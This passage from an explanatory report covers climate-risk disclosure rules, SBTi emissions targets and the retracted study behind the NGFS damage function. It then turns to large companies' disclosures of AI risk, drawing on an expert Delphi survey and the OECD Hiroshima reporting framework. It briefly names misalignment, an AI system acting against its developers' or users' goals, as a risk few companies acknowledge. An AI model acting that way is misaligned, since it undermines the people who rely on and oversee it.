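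Counting disclosures can show which subjects companies discuss and whether more companies discuss them over time, but not whether a company used a sensible scenario or changed its plans afterwards. The TCFD also had an interest in reporting that more companies were following its recommendations, although it published the low figures as well as the high ones.

For *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to recognise the kinds of information the TCFD had asked for, and used it to analyse the reports of companies that publicly supported the task force. They concluded that this support was mostly "cheap talk" and that companies chose to report mainly immaterial information. For instance, a company can describe which committee discusses climate change much more easily than it can publish an estimate of how a carbon tax would affect its profits.

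Text analysis lets researchers compare hundreds of companies consistently and check companies' claims to support an initiative. But the software reads only what companies publish, so it can't distinguish a company that ignored climate risk from one that analysed it thoroughly but didn't publish the analysis. Bingler and her co-authors argue that disclosure should be compulsory. Their finding that voluntary support achieved little is evidence for this, but they did not test whether compulsory disclosure would work better.

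Some evidence on compulsory reporting comes from Britain, which in 2013 began requiring listed companies incorporated there to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with other European ones before and after the change. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

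The estimated effect of the reporting rule is the percentage fall in British companies' emissions minus the percentage fall in the other companies' emissions. If British companies' emissions had fallen by 12 percent and the others' by 4 percent, the estimate would be 8 percentage points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a recession across Europe, but not of events that affected only the British companies. For example, Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, so researchers have to separate its effect from that of the reporting rule.

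This design gives much better evidence of cause and effect than a count of disclosures, because it measures what companies emitted and estimates what would have happened without the rule. The effect on the climate may still have been smaller than 8 percent suggests, because the plants in the study belonged to the EU's emissions trading system, which capped the total emissions of all the plants it covered. When a British company needed fewer permits, another company could buy them and emit more.

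The British result is also weak evidence about the TCFD's scenario test, because British companies had to publish a physical quantity that newspapers, customers and rivals could compare from year to year. A paragraph about resilience in a scenario the company chose itself gives outsiders much less to compare. The two studies differ both in whether companies had to report and in what they reported, so they can't show which difference mattered more.

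### The rules in late 2026

The Financial Stability Board disbanded the TCFD in October 2023 and asked the ISSB to monitor companies' progress instead. The ISSB can't compel anyone to use IFRS S2. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, endorsed the standard in July 2023 and called on its 130 member jurisdictions to consider using it.

By mid-2025, the foundation that oversees the ISSB counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's standards, used them in some other way or were finalising steps to do so. In January 2025, for example, Australia began phasing in compulsory climate reports based on IFRS S2, starting with its largest companies. The count includes jurisdictions that changed the standard or made it voluntary, so two companies that both follow a version of IFRS S2 may report different things.

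The European Union has kept double materiality but applies it to far fewer companies. Its 2022 law would eventually have covered about 50,000. A law passed in early 2026 limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. The EU's advisers on reporting standards also proposed cutting compulsory data points by about 60 percent, and the revised standards are meant to apply from the 2027 financial year.

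Supporters of the change argue that companies were spending too much on reports that few people read. A shorter list could make the important figures easier to find. But the size limits depend on staff and sales, which are poor guides to environmental harm, since a cement works with 300 employees can emit more than a consulting firm with 30,000.

In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule that has never taken effect. The commission suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits and stopped defending it in court in March 2025, after the change of government.

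In 2023, California passed two laws that apply to companies doing business in the state, wherever they are based. One requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions, and the state set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline. The other requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years, following the TCFD's recommendations or an equivalent such as IFRS S2. In November 2025, a federal appeals court blocked the second law, but not the first, while it considered a challenge from business groups, who argue that the second law violates their right to free speech.

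## Climate: shared numbers in company targets and bank scenarios

An oil company that chooses its own climate scenario can pick one that makes its projects look safe, and investors can't easily compare its results with a rival's. One solution is for an outside organisation to give every company the same number, derived from climate research. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) does this for companies' emissions targets. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to estimate their losses from climate change.

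### The carbon budget

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that the warming it causes depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted. The IPCC's sixth assessment estimated that each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. Scientists can therefore calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before reaching a given temperature limit. They call this the remaining carbon budget. The IPCC estimated that the budget from the start of 2020 was 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, and 400 billion for a two-in-three chance.

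The world was emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year at the time. At that rate, the budget of 500 billion tonnes would have lasted 12 and a half years. If emissions had fallen in a straight line to zero, they would have averaged 20 billion tonnes a year and the budget would have lasted 25 years. Reaching zero in 25 years means cutting emissions by 4 percent of the starting amount every year.

SBTi asks companies for almost the same rate. Four organisations, including the conservation group WWF and the UN Global Compact, founded it in 2015 to check whether companies' targets fit the goals of the Paris Agreement. Under its general rule, a company must cut the emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by at least 4.2 percent of their base-year level each year. SBTi took this figure from modelled paths that limit warming to 1.5°C. The figure covers other greenhouse gases as well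 as carbon dioxide, so it does not exactly match the calculation above.

### A target for one firm

A firm that emitted 100,000 tonnes in its base year, 2020, has to cut 4.2 percent of that amount, or 4,200 tonnes, every year. Its target for 2030 is therefore 58,000 tonnes. If it cut 4.2 percent of the previous year's emissions each time, it would still emit about 65,000 tonnes in 2030.

The target applies to emissions in the final year, but warming depends on total emissions over the whole period. A firm that follows the straight line emits 769,000 tonnes from 2021 to 2030. A firm that changes nothing until 2030 and then makes the whole cut at once emits 958,000 tonnes, a quarter more, and meets the same target.

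SBTi deals with part of this problem by counting from 2020 even when a company chooses a later base year. A company with a base year of 2025 has to cut 42 percent in five years, or 8.4 percent a year, but it doesn't have to make up for excess emissions before 2025. SBTi has also accepted a slower minimum rate of 2.5 percent a year for the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers, which for many retailers are far larger than their own.

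### Dividing the budget among firms

Once governments have chosen a temperature limit and how sure they want to be of meeting it, scientists can estimate how much the world can emit in total. That total does not determine what share each firm should get.

Suppose two food manufacturers produce the same amount, but one emits 50,000 tonnes a year and the other emits 100,000 because it never replaced its old boilers. If together they may emit 87,000 tonnes in 2030, they could divide that total in several ways.

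| Rule | Efficient firm | Inefficient firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut by 42 percent | 29,000 | 58,000 | 87,000 |
| Both emit the same amount per unit of output | 43,500 | 43,500 | 87,000 |
| The efficient firm is in a poor country and makes no cut | 50,000 | 37,000 | 87,000 |

Each rule leads to the same warming, so climate science can't establish which is right. The first, SBTi's general rule, is simple, and SBTi can apply it without knowing anything about other companies. But it lets the inefficient firm keep emitting twice as much as its rival for the same output, which in effect rewards it for having polluted more in the past.

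The second rule removes that advantage, but someone has to decide which products are comparable and forecast how much each firm will produce. SBTi uses a version of it in industries with fairly uniform products, such as cement and electricity. The third rule fits the Paris Agreement's principle that countries have different responsibilities and abilities, but someone has to judge which firms deserve more time.

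Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews (2021), in *From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments*, compared seven methods of setting targets by applying them to imaginary companies. The targets varied with the method, and under some methods they did not add up to the global total. Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues (2024), in *Science-based targets miss the mark*, argue more broadly that SBTi applies global average paths to individual companies without properly considering how circumstances differ between countries and industries.

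The objection is right about the label "science-based", which describes the total well but which a company can also use to present its own share as a scientific finding. The uniform rule still has a practical advantage, because companies allowed to choose among several principles of fairness would tend to pick the one that gave them the easiest target.

Even a fair division would limit warming only if enough companies took part. If firms responsible for half of all emissions cut theirs by 42 percent and everyone else's stayed level, total emissions would fall by only 21 percent.

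The budget has also shrunk since SBTi chose its rate. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated in November 2025 that 170 billion tonnes remained for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, about four years of emissions. Staying within that amount would have required a straight-line cut of roughly 12 percent a year from the start of 2026. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects that warming would pass 1.5°C and approach 2°C even if governments kept every pledge.

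If SBTi raised the rate to match the remaining carbon budget, few companies could comply. But keeping the current rate lets companies claim to be in line with 1.5°C while following a path that global emissions have exceeded for years.

### Who controls the standard

SBTi has no legal power over companies and relies on them wanting its approval. In March 2024 it listed the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Walmart, as removed because the companies had not submitted targets in time.

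Companies pay to have their targets checked, so SBTi could lose income if it made the standard too strict. It has since moved the checking into a separate subsidiary. This separates the staff who write the standard from those who deal with paying customers, although both still belong to the same organisation.

A more public dispute followed in April 2024, when SBTi's board announced that it intended to let companies count environmental certificates, including carbon credits, towards their targets for suppliers' and customers' emissions. A carbon credit represents an emissions reduction that somebody else has made, so a company could buy credits instead of changing its supply chain. SBTi staff objected that the board had bypassed the organisation's experts, and called on the chief executive to resign.

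SBTi replied that its standards had not changed and that any change would go through the usual research and consultation. In July it published a review of evidence suggesting that many kinds of carbon credit did not produce the promised emissions reductions. Its chief executive, Luiz Amaral, left the same month, citing personal reasons.

SBTi's board has delegated the power to approve standards to a Technical Council. ESG Post's *SBTi appoints second cohort of independent technical council* reports that SBTi chose 16 experts through an open process, with terms beginning in July 2026. The vice-chair is Piers Forster, a climate scientist who helped write the IPCC's sixth assessment. The council's independence protects the standard from commercial pressure, but its members still have to decide how to divide emissions cuts fairly.

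SBTi announced in November 2025 that companies can set targets under the first version of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard until the end of 2027, and must use the second version for new targets from 2028. Drafts of the second version had lighter requirements for smaller companies in poorer countries than for large ones, which partly addresses the criticism about fairness. The drafts also included a check at the end of each target period on whether a company had done what it promised.

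### A damage estimate for banks

A bank wants to know how many of its borrowers might fail to repay. Climate science doesn't estimate this number, which depends partly on how much climate change harms the economy.

NGFS grew from eight members in 2017 to 152 in January 2026, according to its report *From Principles to Practice* (2026). A group of research institutes builds NGFS's long-term scenarios. IIASA, an Austrian institute that worked on the 2024 edition, lists the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) among its partners.

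The researchers estimate the harm from gradual warming with a damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output. A bank can then work out how the lost output would affect its borrowers' profits, how many more borrowers would default and how much money the bank would lose.

In November 2024, the NGFS published Phase V, its fifth set of long-term scenarios, with a new damage function. The function came from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of PIK had published in Nature that April. The earlier function used only changes in average temperature. The new one also included rainfall and day-to-day swings in temperature, and it allowed a climate shock to affect growth for up to ten years.

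According to NGFS (2024), the new function raised the expected loss of global output in 2050 from between 2 and 5 percent, depending on the scenario, to between 7 and 15 percent. These losses are relative to a world without climate change, and the economy still grows in every scenario. NGFS described the new function as better science but warned users that the estimates were very uncertain and left out some dangers, such as tipping points in the climate system.

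NGFS took its central estimate from this single study only seven months after it was published. This gave NGFS's users newer research but left other scientists little time to find mistakes in it. An IPCC assessment compares many studies, so a mistake in one is less likely to determine the result.

### One country's data

Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, tested the study by repeating its analysis with one country removed at a time. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports that removing any country other than Uzbekistan barely changed the result. Without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss by 2050 fell from 19 percent to 6 percent, and the estimated loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 percent to 23 percent.

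The Uzbek data contained impossible swings, with output falling by almost 90 percent in 2000 and rising by more than 90 percent in some regions in 2010. World Bank figures put the country's actual growth over 40 years between a 0.2 percent loss and a 7.7 percent gain.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the main fault to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted into local currency at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for differences in prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the data showed a huge jump between 1999 and 2000.

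One small country could have this much influence because researchers usually fit such models by choosing the formula with the smallest sum of squared errors, which gives extreme values great weight. If 99 observations each miss the prediction by 3 percentage points, their squared errors add up to 891. A single observation that misses by 90 points adds 8,100, about nine times as much as the other 99 combined. The chosen formula will therefore fit those 99 less well if that brings it closer to the extreme one.

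In a second critique, published in *Matters Arising*, Schötz (2025) questioned how much the data could establish. Kotz and his co-authors had divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, and treated the regions as largely independent. But Schötz found that, after allowing for the climate variables, growth in two regions of the same country had an average correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean that they moved exactly together.

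The effect on a simple average gives an idea of how serious this is. If *n* regions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain as much information as this number of independent regions:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Twenty regions with a correlation of 0.65 provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent regions. A study that treats them as 20 separate pieces of evidence greatly understates its uncertainty. When Schötz corrected for the correlation, the study's results were no longer statistically significant. The original study had found that damages under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but in the corrected version this did not happen before 2100. The correction shows that the economic damage from climate change can't be measured precisely with these data, not that there will be none.

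### Correction and retraction

A revised analysis published in August 2025 corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, changed how the model handled long-term economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The table compares the original and revised results, using figures from the questions and answers and from PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

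| Result for the middle of the century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss of income | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly damage, in 2005 international dollars | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | About 6 times | About 5 times |

The authors concluded that their main findings still held. Hsiang objected that they had changed the method as well as the data, and told the newspaper that science doesn't work by altering an experiment "to get the answer you want". The authors replied in effect that each change answered a point the critics had raised, and that the revised model was less sensitive to Uzbekistan. When the country was removed, the model's estimates stayed within the main range of uncertainty. This is a weak test, because the range had become so wide that the critics' estimate of 6 percent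 also falls at its lower edge.

The two sides also disagree about how far correlation between regions extends. PIK defends the 500-kilometre limit by saying that correlation is very low beyond it. But Schötz had found an average correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart, about the same as for closer ones. Both findings can be true, because most distant pairs of regions are in different countries and have little in common. For regions that share a national economy, however, a limit based on distance misses much of the correlation. Schötz, one of the strongest critics, works at PIK, as the paper's authors do. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his points.

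Nature decided that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute took full responsibility for the oversight and said they would submit a new version for peer review.

Peer reviewers missed the error, although one found the results "unintuitively large" before approving the paper. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, writes that Nature learned of serious flaws more than 18 months before the retraction. If so, the journal knew of them before NGFS adopted the study. Pielke has long criticized how researchers and the media present climate risk, and his article treats the case as a scandal.

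EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the wider field, reporting that its own estimates, based on different data, agree with the retracted ones in sign and order of magnitude. This agreement supports the view that the damage will be serious. It doesn't help a bank much, because losses of 6 percent and 17 percent are of roughly the same order of magnitude but would affect its borrowers very differently.

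### What the network and its users did

NGFS first responded in August 2025 with a notice on its scenarios web page (NGFS, 2024). In it, NGFS told users about the critiques and said that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That was the authors' own view, and nobody had yet reviewed the revision. The notice did not mention that removing one country cut the estimate by two-thirds.

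NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account when applying Phase V, but did not withdraw the scenarios. Many of the outputs did not use the retracted study, including most estimates of the cost of moving to a low-carbon economy and all of the separate short-term scenarios. NGFS promised a new method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific advisory committee. By late October 2026, NGFS had not yet listed the new scenarios among its publications.

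For at least ten months, users had official scenarios with a discredited damage estimate and no replacement. They could use the unaffected outputs, return to an older edition or find their own estimate. In Global Credit Data's *NGFS Scenarios In Action* (2026), a presentation for banks, Tina Emambakhsh, a financial stability expert at the European Central Bank (ECB), still presented Phase V as the latest set of long-term scenarios in February 2026.

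Several large official stress tests had avoided the problem because they used earlier editions of the scenarios. In a stress test, a supervisor assesses whether banks could survive a severe but plausible shock. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists tests by the Bank of England, the ECB and the Bank of Canada that used Phase II, and others in Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan that used Phase III or IV. These tests take so long to prepare that supervisors are often an edition behind.

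In a 2026 critique cited by the EDHEC institute, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, argued that the study's method of adding up a shock's effects over several years probably exaggerated the damage. Banks would benefit from a lower estimate because it could reduce the losses they have to prepare for, but outsiders can check the argument against the study's public data and code.

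NGFS says that it is not liable for any use of its scenarios and that banks remain responsible for their own risk management. This is reasonable for a voluntary network that gives its data away. But few banks have the staff to repeat an econometric study of the whole world, and a bank that replaced the official number with a lower one would seem to be hiding something. The banks were therefore poorly placed to check the estimate, even though they were formally responsible for it.

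### Why a shared number makes banks wrong together

Suppose ten banks each estimate the economic damage separately, with a typical error of 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, two banks facing identical risks typically report estimates 5 or 6 points apart, and a supervisor won't know whether the difference reflects their lending or their methods. But the average of the ten estimates is typically wrong by only about 1.3 points, because the errors partly cancel out.

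Suppose instead that all ten use the same estimate, again with a typical error of 4 points. Differences between the banks' results then come from their loans and the rest of their models, so the supervisor can compare them more easily. But the errors no longer cancel out, so the average is typically wrong by 4 points, about three times as much as before. Nothing in the banks' reports would reveal this error, because they all use the same estimate.

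The banks may then all make the same mistake. If the estimate is too high, they could withdraw credit from the same vulnerable regions at once, including poor ones that need to borrow to protect themselves. If it is too low, they could all hold too little capital against the same losses. AI companies that base their risk estimates on the same few uplift studies can also all make the same mistake.

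The shared number also made the error easier to find. Critics had a strong reason to check a study that central banks and the World Bank were using, and Kotz and his co-authors had made their data and code public. The same currency mistake in one bank's private model might have gone unnoticed for years.

Supervisors could keep much of the benefit of a shared number by asking every bank to run the same scenario with two or three different damage functions. Suppose one bank's expected losses rise from 2 to 3 percent of its loans when it switches functions, and another's rise from 2 to 8 percent. The supervisor could still compare the two banks, and would also know that the second bank's safety depends on which function is right, which economists haven't settled. The banks would have more work to do, and the results would be less tidy.

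### From the global economy to one factory

Even a correct estimate of global damage would be little help to a bank in predicting whether a particular borrower's factory will flood. Emambakhsh's slides list this among the difficulties of the ECB's climate stress tests, which can cover about 2.3 million firms and 1,600 banks. NGFS projections are mostly for whole regions of the world and only sometimes for a country or an industry. The ECB's analysts therefore map each firm and score its address for hazards such as floods and wildfires.

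The hazard scores also have weaknesses. Fiedler, Pitman and colleagues (2021) warn in *Business risk and the emergence of climate analytics* that businesses are using global climate models for purposes the models were not designed for. These models divide the world into cells often about 100 kilometres wide. One cell can contain a mountain, a river valley and a coast, but the model calculates a single average rainfall for it. Whether a factory floods may depend on much smaller details, such as a drain, a river wall or two metres of elevation.

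Analysts can use finer regional models or statistical methods to estimate conditions within a cell. These produce more detailed maps, but the detail can be misleading. If the global model puts a storm track in the wrong place, a finer model that takes its starting conditions from it will place the rainfall in the wrong valley. Global models are much more reliable for the IPCC's main uses, such as estimating how average temperatures respond to emissions.

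Companies that sell risk scores have to make many such choices, and they often keep their methods secret. *Let's get physical* (Hain, Kölbel and Leippold, 2022) compared six measures of firms' exposure to physical climate risk and found that they differed substantially for the same firms, even when the methods were similar. An investor trying to avoid the most exposed companies would therefore exclude different ones depending on which score they bought.

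A buyer who compares several scores and finds that they disagree at least knows that some of them must be wrong. Most banks will not buy six scores, and a bank with only one cannot make this comparison. Averaging several scores may not help much, because the providers may rely on the same climate models and flood maps. Researchers would have to compare the scores with the damage that firms later suffer to find out which are accurate, but companies seldom publish losses for each site.

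For a single factory, a bank may learn more from the height of the ground floor, local flood records and an engineer's inspection than from a score. Gathering this information is practical for a large loan but not for millions of small ones, so supervisors will probably keep using scores for the whole banking system. In its strategy for 2026 and 2027, NGFS plans guidance on applying its scenarios to individual firms and households.

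## What large companies disclose about AI risk

Most companies exposed to the risks of AI are banks, retailers, drug makers and manufacturers that use AI in their own work rather than train frontier models. Their number is growing quickly. Among American companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33 percent in January 2026 to 42 percent in August, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?*, a study of what the world's largest companies say about AI risk (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The laws on frontier developers place few duties on companies that only use AI, and no common standard specifies which AI risks they should report.

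### What 200 companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech studied the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and found 7,085 passages by searching for terms related to AI and its risks. A language model labelled each passage with any of 24 risks that the company acknowledged in it, and a human reviewer checked the result for every company and every risk.

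A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it said anywhere that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it did not describe a response. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and the average company acknowledged about three of the 24 risks.

An estimated 62 percent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged nothing, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way. The published figures imply that about 65 of the 100 randomly drawn companies acknowledged nothing. Each of those 100 stands for nine companies, so the estimate is 32 + 9 × 65, or 617 companies out of 1,000.

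Among the 100 largest companies, 41 percent acknowledged discrimination as an AI risk, 35 percent weapons and cyberattacks, 29 percent fraud and scams, 26 percent loss of privacy, and 25 percent the devaluation of human creativity. These five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements. None of the companies mentioned the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI, or the danger that developers racing one another will neglect safety.

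The categories are broad. A bank that warns about AI-written malware and a developer that warns about engineered viruses both count under "weapons and cyberattacks", so the 35 percent figure doesn't measure how many companies have considered biological weapons. Labelling also takes judgement. In a test of the method on 500 passages, human coders agreed with the language model at least as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement between humans was sometimes only moderate. Gaps of two or three percentage points between risks therefore mean little.

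Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose AI. They acknowledged about eight risks each, more than any other group. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will act against its developers' or users' goals.

Part of this gap may come from the choice of documents. The researchers wanted to study how companies govern AI as a whole, so they left out model cards, the technical reports that developers publish with individual models. A developer that discussed misalignment only in its model cards would therefore appear to have said nothing about it. The sample also excludes the leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because they were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it. The 15 percent figure therefore describes large listed technology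 companies, not frontier developers as a group.

Whether a company acknowledges a risk does not show how well it manages that risk. Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described safeguards, three more than had acknowledged any risk. At least three companies therefore described a safeguard without acknowledging any risk. The others seldom linked a particular safeguard to a particular risk. For instance, a company might report that humans review its AI systems' decisions without saying whether they are looking for bias, fraud or factual errors.

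The researchers wrote to 178 of the companies in June 2026 to fill gaps in the record, but only 16 replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample fund the research group. The data and code are public, so others can check the coding.

### What 272 experts consider most serious

To judge whether companies were acknowledging the right risks, the researchers compared them with a ranking from their own Delphi study a few months earlier, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, they see a summary of everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can change their minds without deferring to the best-known participants.

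This study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective steps. They also judged how vulnerable different industries were and who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

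The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody adds safeguards, alongside the share of large companies that acknowledged them.

| Risk | Experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Competition that leads developers to neglect safety | 16.6% | 0% |
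| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

The order within the table matters little, because the five average severities range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts' estimates fell for every risk with practical safeguards, but five risks stayed above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

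The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new safeguards are introduced. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate and warn readers not to infer one. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, but the risks overlap. A single AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

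The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. A pandemic that killed two million people would count, and so would AI-assisted fraud costing a little over $20 billion a year, if experts added up losses over the five years. Two experts could therefore both estimate 15 percent while having quite different events in mind.

A Delphi study shows what a group of experts believes after hearing each other's reasons, but those beliefs may still be wrong. Well-informed forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the Active Site laboratory trial, and nobody will be able to check most of the Delphi estimates before 2030. Specialists in a danger also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. About a fifth of the 826 experts the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and people who worry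 about AI may have been more willing to take part.

The panel is not fully independent of the other assessments either. Many of its participants co-wrote the paper, and its authors include Stephen Casper, who helped write the 2026 Safety Report, and Marta Ziosi, who helped draft the EU's Code of Practice.

The experts assigned the most responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to public bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable and gave them much less responsibility. Further evidence can't settle who is responsible as it might settle the size of a risk, because the answer depends partly on what people think developers owe to others. The researchers did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost, so a company can learn from the results what worries experts but not where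 more spending would do the most good.

### Whether expert priorities reach company reports

Companies acknowledged the risks that experts rated most severe no more often than other risks. Across 23 risks, the correlation between the experts' severity ratings and the number of companies acknowledging each risk was −0.16, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. With so few risks, the margin of error includes a modest positive relationship, but not a strong one.

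Companies' disclosures more closely matched experts' ratings of vulnerability. For each extra point experts gave an industry on a five-point scale of vulnerability to a risk, its companies were about seven percentage points more likely to acknowledge that risk. For example, 67 percent of the largest companies in the industries most vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity mentioned it, compared with 17 percent in moderately vulnerable ones. Even so, companies in industries that experts rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77 percent of the time.

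Companies seemed no more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts held them responsible for it. Experts held companies that deploy AI most responsible for the risks that arise when AI agents interact with one another, but only 1 percent of those companies acknowledged such risks. Among providers of chips, computing power and data, 40 percent acknowledged environmental harm, the risk for which experts held them most responsible. Climate reporting may explain the higher share, because many of these providers already had to measure their energy use and emissions.

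Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on other people. The pattern of disclosure fits this explanation, since a company can lose a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool, while a concentration of power might well increase its profits. Climate reporting rules are divided over the same distinction, between financial materiality (risks to the company) and impact materiality (the company's effects on others). The researchers could test their explanation by comparing companies under European rules, which cover both kinds, with American companies, but they break down their results only by industry and by the company's role in AI.

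Some companies, such as soft drinks makers, can do nothing about a race between AI developers and have no obvious reason to discuss it in an annual report. That reasoning does not apply to the 13 developers, but none of them mentioned the race either. Google's leaders were nevertheless among those who publicly supported slowing AI development later in 2026.

The comparison tests whether companies had reached priorities similar to the experts' by themselves or from earlier assessments, such as the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report. For the most severe risks, they mostly had not. The comparison can't show that companies ignored the experts' advice, because the Delphi study came out in June 2026 and about nine in ten of the company documents date from 2025 or earlier.

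Under one proposal, every large company would report on a short common list of risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, plus the risks to which its industry is especially vulnerable and those for which its role in AI makes it responsible. A bank that deploys AI agents, for example, would report on cyberattacks, fraud and the interactions between agents, and say which safeguard addresses each risk. Expert assessments would then directly influence company reports. Any mistakes in the assessments would also carry over, so whoever ran the scheme would need to update the lists as the evidence changed.

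### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD runs a voluntary reporting scheme for AI. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began at its 2023 summit in Japan. Since February 2025, organisations that develop or use advanced AI have been able to publish answers to a common set of questions about how they manage its risks.

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports submitted under the framework, and surveyed and interviewed people who might use them. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Their reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find that one had described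 its ethics committee and the other its software tests.

Many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how, which is partly why companies replied that they had a privacy policy but said little about what was in it. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described attempts to break their own models' safeguards but rarely said how often the attempts succeeded. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms, relying instead on links to documents they had already published. If a company later edits a linked page, readers cannot use the report to track the change.

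The flexible questions let very different organisations take part, including three with fewer than ten employees. A strict form might have produced better data, but from fewer companies, and participation was already low. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the scheme submitted a report.

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a revised version of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. More than 50 organisations promised to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the OECD (2026). The old form had an empty box for organisations to describe how they classified AI risks. The new one adds a list of options to tick and marks which questions suit developers of models, developers of applications and companies that deploy AI.

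One option is that the organisation aligns its risk categories with outside sources, and the form gives the International AI Safety Report as an example. This is a rare direct link between an international scientific assessment and a company's own reporting, but it is weak because a company can name the Safety Report without saying which findings it used or what it changed as a result. Readers would learn much more from a follow-up question asking for one finding and the company's response to it, which a well-run company could answer in an hour.

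In other, more probing new questions, the OECD asks who has the authority to release a system, what evidence they need, and at what point a severe risk becomes "unreasonable". An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead of stating a limit. Tick boxes make reports easier to compare but hide differences in effort, since two days of testing by two employees would get the same tick as two months of testing by a specialist team.

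Saeri and colleagues point out that the form also has no questions about which AI risks the organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could complete it without naming any danger from its own products. Answering is voluntary, and nobody has to verify the answers.

### AI in the annual report

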